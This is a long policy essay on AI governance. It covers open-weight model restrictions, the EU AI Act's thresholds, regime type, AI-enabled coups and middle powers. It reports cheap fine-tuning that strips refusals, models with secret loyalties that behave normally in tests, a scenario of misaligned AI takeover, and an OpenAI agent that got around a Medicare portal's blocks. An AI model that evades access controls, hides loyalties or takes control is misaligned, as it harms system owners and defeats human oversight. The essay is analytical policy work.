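An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, change and run. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting such models may not improve safety, even though it appears to put safety ahead of access.

Some countries have too few advanced chips to train their own models. Gomes argues that if people there can't download one, some will turn to unauthorised tools, some will depend on foreign cloud companies, and some will move to suppliers that Western regulators can't reach. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Restricting downloads also doesn't fix a weakness that open and closed models share. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through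 the company's own paid service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Gomes would rather build checks into AI chips, overseen by an international body with a role like the IAEA's.

Most of the evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples suggest that people get around bans, but they don't measure how government restrictions on open models affect misuse.

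The July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face is a more direct example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Defenders needed a capable model without those blocks, although companies could also give vetted security teams special access to closed models.

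The case for restriction is that nobody can recall a published model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large open model from Meta for under $200. The abilities users could unlock this way are growing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by only several months.

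MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to pass the same safety reviews as closed ones, with a ban on those that fail. He accepts that users can strip the safeguards from both kinds but, unlike Gomes, thinks safeguards are still worth requiring. He also thinks banning models that fail could work well enough, because most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and both are subject to American law. This would probably stop ordinary companies, but it would do much less to stop a determined group with its own computers and a copy from abroad, so MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China.

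So the disagreement is largely about whom a restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares release policies by whether controls bind the people of greatest concern, what substitutes those people have, and how much a release helps defenders. Withholding an American model delays everyone, including attackers, if no equivalent exists. If anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model, withholding the American one delays almost nobody and leaves the market to China. Just Security, another law and policy publication, has given a similar warning.

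*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes scaling scrutiny of open models to how they compare with the best closed ones. Open models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring after release, while models well behind the frontier would get light treatment. This seems sensible, but most current evaluations don't make the comparison systematically. The baseline also shifts with each release, so ten releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot, even though the rule would treat each one leniently.

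American officials have threatened stronger action than they have taken. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3, the White House accused it of copying an Anthropic model through disguised queries and of using export-controlled chips in Thailand. Bessent said sanctions were possible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that neither accusation is about open weights, so rules against open models would not address the alleged conduct. By November the administration was considering only whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

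Broad limits may instead come from China. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that could require approval to export models that were trained with 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten. If China adopts these rules and applies them to published weights, the argument that American restraint only helps Chinese models will be much weaker at the frontier.

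### Telling misdirection from dislike

Almost any rule looks misdirected to someone who loses by it, so a critic who uses the word should first name the law's stated goal, then name a harm that falls within that goal and that the law leaves uncovered or makes worse. Before looking at the evidence, the critic should also say what findings would show the problem and what findings would clear the law. The claim "Nuclear licensing is too slow" fails this test. The claim "Licensing exists to protect public health, and delay keeps coal plants open" passes the first two steps, but the critic still has to show that licensing, and not finance, caused the delay.

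The EU AI Act is a good test case for whether strong governance is aimed at the right thing. One of its stated goals is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are presumed to carry "systemic risk" under the Act.

Gomes identifies the uncovered harm as coming from small open models whose users have removed the safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which generally means using more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is about 3 × 10²³. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a hundred short examples takes very roughly 10¹⁷, or about three million times less,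 so a user could remove every safeguard while staying far below the threshold. The OECD (2024) noted after a meeting of its expert group on AI futures that some experts regard computing thresholds as arbitrary. Members of the group also pointed out that most AI rules leave out companies that rent out computing power.

The Act's defenders argue that it ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, so the threshold is meant to cover the models where new dangers should appear first. They add that developers can estimate training computation before release but can't estimate harm, and that the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as systemic. Other rules may also apply to a finished product that contains a modified model, and criminal law still applies to anyone who misuses one.

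Testers could settle the matter by taking open models from below the threshold, removing their safeguards as an attacker would, and comparing them with models above it on dangerous tasks. If the smaller models perform much worse, the Act is aimed about right. If they perform nearly as well and the Commission designates none of them, the critics are right that the Act is misdirected for this harm. So far, the critics have shown a gap in the rules, but not how much harm results from it.

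## Regime type and democratic stability as variables

A power to inspect AI developers can protect the public or help a government watch its critics, depending a good deal on who governs. GO-Science's six axes, the 14 dimensions of Kilian and colleagues, and RAND's two axes all omit regime type, meaning how democratic or autocratic a state is. Leaving it out is risky because AI could substantially affect who rules, and who rules could substantially affect how a country governs AI.

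### How AI could change who rules

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, and within hours 190 members had entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their jobs half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed Yoon's orders would probably have kept the members out.

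Governments also depend on citizens for money. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from a few companies, and that reason would weaken. The nearest comparison is with oil states, where the evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that oil generally hadn't made them more autocratic. The comparison is also imperfect because oil states still need citizens as soldiers, and a state with advanced AI might not.

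In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three conditions that could let a small group seize power with AI, even in an established democracy:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state replaces officers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. People can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. An AI workforce would do so only if its developers had trained it to.
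- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody at an AI company trains a model to serve him while it behaves normally in tests. If ministries and armies adopt the model, he controls part of the state without holding any office. Models that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** One project gets so far ahead that the few people in charge of it have hacking, weapons design and planning abilities that nobody else can match or perhaps even detect.

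Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Sharing access is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that rival teams merge, which would give fewer people control of the best AI. In scenarios that varied only the intensity of the race, a merger would look purely beneficial.

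No coup has yet relied on AI, so the argument rests on reasoning about why past coups failed. It also assumes that the plotters' AI does what they want. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted this, arguing that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. The commenter thought an attempted coup might therefore make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over. If that is right, political stability also lowers the risk of an AI takeover.

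### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Surveillance does not require such a leap in technology, and researchers have measured some of its effects. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) combined nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news-based records of local protests, demands and threats. They found that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police and security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

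Testing whether the AI then reduced unrest was harder, because places that expect unrest buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather conditions that make protest more likely for reasons unrelated to police purchases, at least when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. In a prefecture with an average stock of security AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same weather raised unrest by only about 0.69, a quarter less. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies did not weaken the effect of weather on unrest.

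The estimate is fairly uncertain. In the basic version it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, though it does better with controls for population. It also covers only reported incidents, so it can't show whether people became more content or just more careful. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. But they found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of decline in dependence on human enforcers, on a larger scale.

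Security contracts also benefited the AI companies that won them. Two years after winning its first security contract in an area with political unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to have started exporting. A regime's demand for political control can therefore shape what its AI industry builds and what other governments can buy.

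### How the regime changes AI governance

Courts, a free press, auditors and elections give people outside the government ways to find and stop misuse. Amsterdam built a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. In testing, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship and people with non-Western nationalities more often than others, and the city dismantled it after a series of bias audits. The Moscow metro introduced Sfera, which lets passengers pay by face. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting, and Russia's biometric data law exempts the police and security services from its limits.

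*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable repression to differ strongly between regimes, but they found such features in all six countries. For example, American police officers who search a national network of number-plate cameras must record why, but they often write something so vague that an audit is useless. British police have wide discretion over when to use vans with live facial recognition, because no dedicated law governs the technology.

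This is good evidence that democracies build tools an autocrat would like, but weaker evidence that regime type makes no difference to what happens once the tools exist. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English and left the study of features that limit abuse to later research. Some of their findings suggest that regime type does matter. The only system that officials formally dismantled was Dutch, and only the Dutch and British systems had well-documented outside evaluations. Information about oversight was scarcest for the Chinese and Russian systems and for Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick targets in Gaza. Military secrecy may therefore matter about as much as regime type.

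Autocracies can hide failures more easily than democracies can. The Soviet government didn't officially admit the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant until 1989. Less than two weeks after that explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret for fear of alarming the Americans, and it stayed secret for 30 years. But the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, and the public knew about the fire within days. Foreign regulators would need to learn of a serious AI accident about as quickly.

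Institutional checks slow governments down. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Act covers far more, so the comparison overstates China's advantage in speed. Democratic governments can also move fast when the law already lets the executive act alone, as the Commerce Department did with its June letter to Anthropic. Speed seems to depend more on how many people can block a decision than on whether a country holds elections.

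### Whether democracies keep their promises

International coordination depends on governments keeping their promises, so regime type matters to AI scenarios if some regimes keep theirs more reliably. The usual starting point is James Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home, a loss he called audience costs. If voters can punish a bluff more easily than a dictator's subjects can, democratic leaders will bluff less, and other governments should take their threats more seriously.

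In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out altogether. There is less support for the conclusion that this makes democracies' threats more effective. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) examined more than 200 military threats between states and found that those made by democracies were no more likely to succeed. Jessica Weeks (2008) suggested that this is partly because many autocrats can also be punished at home. A party elite can punish a leader who embarrasses it, while personal dictators prevent anyone from doing so. On this view, whether Xi Jinping's colleagues could remove him matters more to the credibility of China's threats than whether China holds elections.

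A treaty on AI would be a promise of restraint rather than a threat. The closest evidence on whether democracies would keep it comes from studies of military alliances, and it conflicts. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to break their alliance commitments in wartime. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid, and suggested that changing majorities make democratic policy unstable. A newly elected party may feel little loyalty to its predecessor's agreements.

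Regime type is a poor guide to whether a state will keep an AI agreement. It is probably a better guide to whether others will catch the state cheating, since a training run is harder to hide where employees can talk to reporters and legislators can demand documents. Audience costs don't add credibility to threats of the kind of covert sabotage that mutual deterrence over AI relies on, because voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard.

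### One future under three regimes

Suppose in 2030 a country has very high regulatory capacity. Its AI agency has inspectors in every large laboratory, keeps records of who uses the strongest models, and can order a developer to withdraw a model within a day. Relations with the rival power are bad and there is no treaty. The inspectors find that a model the police use to identify terrorists is also flagging people who attended legal protests.

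| | Stable democracy | Eroding democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | The minister and a parliamentary committee | The president's office, which sits on it | The ruling party, which asks if the model misses any real threats |
| What follows | A newspaper publishes it and a court suspends the model for eight months | Someone leaks it, a court orders a suspension, and the police carry on under a new name | The police keep the model and the public hears nothing |
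| Who else the agency acts against | Any developer whose model has the same fault | A developer that funds the opposition, over a minor fault | Developers whose chatbots discuss banned subjects |
| What foreign governments can believe | Most published test results | Some results, but they can't tell which | Few results that touch on politics, perhaps more on pathogens |

All three countries would get the same scores for capacity, coordination and rivalry. The democracy's checks have a drawback, since for eight months its police lack a tool that might have stopped an attack. The autocracy could still be a useful partner against some dangers, because an engineered pathogen threatens its rulers too.

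The eroding democracy is the hardest for outsiders to plan around. If British hospitals relied on its safety tests to choose AI systems, Britain might not notice that the tests had become unreliable until a bad model from a favoured company had passed, because the testing agency would have the same name, laws and forms as before. Britain would have discounted the autocracy's tests from the start. A planner could watch for earlier signs, such as whether the president can dismiss the head of the agency at will, whether the government obeys court orders, and whether inspectors still publish findings that embarrass the government.

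### How fast regimes change

Political systems can change quickly enough to matter in scenarios for 2030. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for 2025, with most of the fall in 2025. A decline of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, eight in Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić, and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi and in Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

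The parts of the American score that fell furthest are among those that matter most for AI. The ratings for Congress's ability to constrain the president and for freedom of expression fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year and from 0.94 to 0.73 in two years, respectively. The rating for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws. He also dismissed independent inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside government and would be among those expected to discover a federal agency's misuse of an AI system.

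Countries can also recover quickly. Democracy began to improve in Brazil after its 2022 election and in Poland after its 2023 election, and Mauritius went from an autocracy back to a democracy within about two years. Poland still hasn't returned to its 2015 level, partly because some of what the previous government did has been hard to undo.

Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy, which has free and fair elections but weaker checks on its leaders than a liberal democracy. Sania and colleagues, who gathered most of their evidence in the summer of 2025, still listed it as a liberal democracy. The new label doesn't yet reflect any change in elections, because V-Dem re-scores these only in election years and the 2025 figures use the 2024 election. Ahead of the November 2026 midterms, the legal website Verfassungsblog warned that a bill in Congress and a case before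 the Supreme Court could endanger free and fair elections too.

V-Dem's scores are expert judgements, which alarming news may influence. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. Their article came out before Trump's second term, and the dismissals and executive orders of that term are facts that don't depend on expert ratings. Still, their argument is a reason to take the direction of the American change in V-Dem's scores more seriously than its exact size.

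Regime type can be treated as fixed for most countries. V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, which leaves about two thirds of the 179 it ranks without a clear trend. A planner can reasonably hold China's regime fixed until 2030, since it already scores among the lowest. Holding the United States fixed is much harder to justify, and this matters because American companies build most of the frontier models that other countries depend on.

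### Taking sides, and official caution

A regime axis may also turn scenarios into a story about a good America and a bad China. Readers might then assume that American AI is safe because voters can remove the president, or that China has nothing to offer on biological risks. A story in which the United States has become just another autocracy would be as careless, since its courts still rule against the government and its press still reports on it. Scenario builders can avoid much of this by describing particular checks, such as whether a court can stop the police from using a model. That question applies to any country, and the answer may differ between a country's police and its army.

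Government teams have a more practical reason to avoid the subject. If a British official writes a scenario in which the United States becomes an autocracy, a newspaper may eventually print it. The subject is more awkward closer to home, because the ten countries that V-Dem newly counts as autocratizing, as listed by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, include the United Kingdom and Italy as well as the United States. GO-Science's rule of leaving out British policy would excuse its team from asking about Britain, but not about the United States, Britain's main supplier of AI.

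Officials could describe the problem as one of dependence, which they already discuss. A department might ask what it would do if an ally's safety agency came under political control, without saying which ally or how. This would leave out some detail, and the exercise might never cover a company or president using AI to stay in power. Universities and independent institutes can write about that case more freely.

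## Middle powers in scenarios built around the United States and China

A British hospital that runs on American AI has no say in American elections or in talks between the United States and China, and most of the world is in the same position. Scenarios that vary only the relationship between those two countries usually describe what happens to other countries without giving them decisions to make. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, for example, countries outside the core depend on foreign systems. Some countries outside the United States and China are middle powers, which lack first-rank frontier AI developers but have markets, supply-chain positions or diplomatic weight they can use.

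The Netherlands is the usual example of a country left out of scenarios with only two players. Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In 2019 the Dutch government held back ASML's licence to ship one to a Chinese chipmaker, and Chinese factories have had to make AI chips with older equipment. If a bigger lead lets the leader be safer, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, Dutch export decisions affect how careful an American laboratory can be.

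The reply is that the Netherlands was carrying out American policy. American officials had lobbied for the Dutch decision, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to block sales itself. Europe also has few resources of its own for an AI race. According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its start-ups received 6% of the venture capital that went to AI start-ups in 2023.

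The Dutch had some effect of their own. The United States restricted sales of older chip-making machines to China in October 2022, but the Dutch rules did not take effect until September 2023. Chinese factories bought many of the machines in the meantime. A middle power can delay or weaken a superpower's policy even if it could not have started one.

### Sources of leverage and what they cost to use

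Chips give middle powers their strongest leverage. Besides ASML's machines, AI developers need processors that TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory that comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. They also need photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for printing circuits, which comes mainly from Japan.

Japan tried using this kind of leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, and Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese goods. The measures also gave some of Japan's best customers a reason to depend on it less, and the Korean government funded domestic suppliers. Japan withdrew the measures in 2023.

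Retaliation can also come before any benefit. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers faced shortages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Taiwan would risk more, because withholding chips from American companies would endanger the American support it relies on against China. South Korean companies would lose orders to their American rival Micron, and their memory factories in China need Washington's permission to import equipment.

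The EU's leverage is its market. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CFG would like to promote as a global baseline. Their signatures don't show whether the EU can enforce its rules. Using market access as leverage also leaves Europeans without some products, as when Meta kept its multimodal models out of the EU in 2024, and it risks trade retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

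Gulf states have energy and capital. Abu Dhabi is building a data centre campus with American partners that should eventually draw 5 gigawatts, and its investment fund MGX has put money into OpenAI. But the chips for the campus need American export licences. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, giving up a good part of its business with China for a place in the American supply chain.

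Talent is harder for a government to use because people leave. Ilya Sutskever studied in Toronto before he co-founded OpenAI in California, and CFG reports that about 30% of European unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021. A democracy can't reasonably forbid people to leave, but it can pay them more. CFG recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry salaries, though this would probably cause resentment among other civil servants.

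Votes are the easiest leverage for middle powers to use, but also the weakest. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States opposed. The panel can advise but can't compel developers to do anything.

### Scenario work from Canada, Europe and Africa

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day scenario workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), summarise it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that ran the event with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The scenarios varied how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart. That produced five scenarios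 for 2030:

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | Disruption, and people gradually losing their place in decisions | Coordinated regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
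| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperation to prevent its development |

The scenarios have no variable for relations between Washington and Beijing, or for regulation. Rivalry depends on how many developers succeed, and cooperation appears only as a remedy. Canada isn't an actor in any of the five scenarios, although they were written in Ottawa. Leaving it out is sensible for officials who want to prepare for things they can't control, but it means readers can't compare worlds in which middle powers behave differently.

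If the leading powers won't cooperate now, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that other governments, including middle powers, lay foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later. Ireland set a decent precedent when it promoted a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly adopted in 1961, seven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. But the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and it isn't clear that today's leading powers feel the same about frontier AI.

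CFG instead used its five scenarios to test policies. Its evaluators started with more than 40 options for Europe and rated each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in all five scenarios. They also stated their confidence in each option and voted for their top ten. Twenty options remained, ranging from hardening AI models against misuse to building a secure European data centre.

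This method favours policies that do fairly well in every scenario. An option that would be decisive in an arms race but useless otherwise would tend to drop out. CFG more or less accepts this, saying it prefers robust options to scenario-specific ones. The harder problem is that CFG also calls the twenty policies a system in which missing parts undermine the whole. Its first urgent action is to unify Europe's capital markets, which it rates as low in tractability and high in difficulty. If that fails, the other nineteen may be less robust than their scores suggest.

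CFG gives middle powers a role in some versions of its Arms Race scenario. After near-miss crises push the great powers into an uneasy balance, Europe and neutral countries set up monitoring and auditing that help ease tensions.

African Futures and Innovation, a programme of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, takes the opposite view of who matters in *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*. The programme has four scenarios of the world to 2050, which differ mainly in the global order they describe: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War. In World@War, African incomes per head stagnate or fall, and China's economy ends up 60% larger than America's, compared with 22% larger on the programme's current path. The programme concedes that even this scenario doesn't adequately account for AI outside human control.

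African Futures and Innovation argues that a close race is good news because global rules need both superpowers to agree, and neither will while it is far ahead. It puts the American lead at about seven months and calls that parity. It points out that nuclear weapons were used only when one country had them, and that arms control followed once the Soviet Union caught up. Frameworks from the UN, the G7 or the EU will struggle without the two powers.

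Governments have also reached nuclear agreements without parity, founding the IAEA in 1957 and agreeing a partial test ban in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that parity can make AI development less safe, since a leader with no lead can't slow down for safety without falling behind. Even so, parity may make governments more willing to negotiate while making each month of caution riskier for them. It would then matter whether they reach an agreement before someone builds advanced AI. A seven-month gap may not feel like parity either, if AI starts to speed up its own development.

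The programme also calls for an end to open-weight models at the frontier because nobody can switch them off. Gomes, by contrast, worries about what happens to countries with few chips, many of them in Africa, if they can't download a model.

### Proposals for acting together

Middle powers could offer their help to one side in return for a share of the benefits. A plan from Forethought, a research organisation in Britain, assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that other democracies will be left behind by default. Its reasoning is that the United States needs chip-making allies because it can't be sure of beating China, and that those allies should bargain while it still needs them. The plan's weakness is that a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful has little need to keep its promises to the allies who helped it. They would therefore want their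 share in advance, or in a form that Washington couldn't easily take back, such as advanced data centres on their own soil. Helping one side to win also speeds up the race.

Joint development would avoid that dependence. CFG proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, that would have enough computing power to train frontier models and would be linked to what CFG calls bridge powers: the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. CFG extrapolates that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion each by 2027, an amount a group of rich countries could pay. They would still have to buy most of the chips from American companies under American export rules. They would also have to decide which members' militaries could use the models, a question CERN did not face.

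Other proposals aim to stop the leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. Critics object that countries outside the treaty would continue development. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter them without worldwide adoption.

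Middle powers control much of that supply chain, so some advocates of a halt want them to form a coalition without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and to deter both. These advocates assume that middle-power governments would fear extinction, or permanent domination by a superpower, more than retaliation. The main criticism is that the United States could pressure members one at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight countries cut off supplies to anyone who tries to build superintelligence. The halt works as long as six take part, and it is worth 10 to each of the eight. Washington threatens the members one at a time with a loss of 12 if they stay. The first two leave, because each would end up with −2 by staying but still gets 10 by leaving, since the remaining members keep the halt going. The third member's exit would end the halt, but it leaves too, because 0 is better than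 −2. Washington has then broken the coalition without carrying out any of its threats.

If the members take the danger seriously enough to value the halt at 100, the first two still leave, because they get 100 by leaving and 88 by staying. The third stays, because it would get nothing by leaving. Strong belief in the danger is therefore enough to keep the smallest workable coalition together, but the spare members would stay only if they were offered compensation, or faced a penalty for leaving, of more than 12.

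The figures don't account for how long a cut-off would take to have an effect. American companies already own enormous numbers of chips and could keep training with them for years afterward, and TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. A coalition like this would therefore have to act long before most governments were frightened.

### Which countries connect the two research systems

To serve as a bridge between the United States and China, a country needs people who work with both sides. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) looked for such countries in almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. Raw counts of joint papers are misleading because big countries collaborate a lot with everybody. In 2021, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations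 and about 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each link with random networks that kept every country's total collaborations and number of partners about the same, and they did the same for citations. They then tracked whether each link was becoming stronger or weaker than chance would predict.

The United States and China have moved steadily apart since 2000 by this measure, although the number of papers they write together has grown. Other leading countries fall into several groups:

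| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | UK, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The groups are approximate. Australia and Spain appear elsewhere in the analysis among countries drawing closer to both powers, and India has moved away from the United States but remains close to it.

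The table is a poor guide to political alignment. Taiwan's place in the last row does not match its government's position, and the data end before the American chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT. Academic papers also miss much of what frontier companies do. The study is more useful on Europe. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain, Germany, France and Italy collaborate significantly with smaller neighbours but not with one another, so a joint laboratory among them would start from weak research ties.

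### Australia and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact minor.

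*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, describes how Canberra found out, as shown in emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, and on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

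At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia has competent cyber agencies, but it depended on a foreign company to tell it that the company's own software had broken in.

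Soon afterwards, on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to accept independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). He accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The review also suggested an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

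A parliamentary committee then published 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants evaluators inside AI laboratories with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training models abroad could satisfy this through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely partly on other countries' evaluators. The committee also heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions, including those of close allies, can affect which models Australians can use.

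The Australian government wants leverage as well as rules. It hopes companies will train models in Australia, which officials think would give the country more access and influence. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* argues that the country also needs its own public computing power, partly to be a stronger partner when negotiating access to the best models. Foreign Minister Penny Wong planned to tell parliament on 24 November that Australia would work with partners so that the AI race "does not reward speed over prudence", citing the country's past work on nuclear non-proliferation (The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*).

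None of this is law yet. The government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027. OpenAI has said that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which suggests that the requirement wouldn't burden it much. A foreign developer with no business in Australia wouldn't have to report, but its agents could reach the same government websites.

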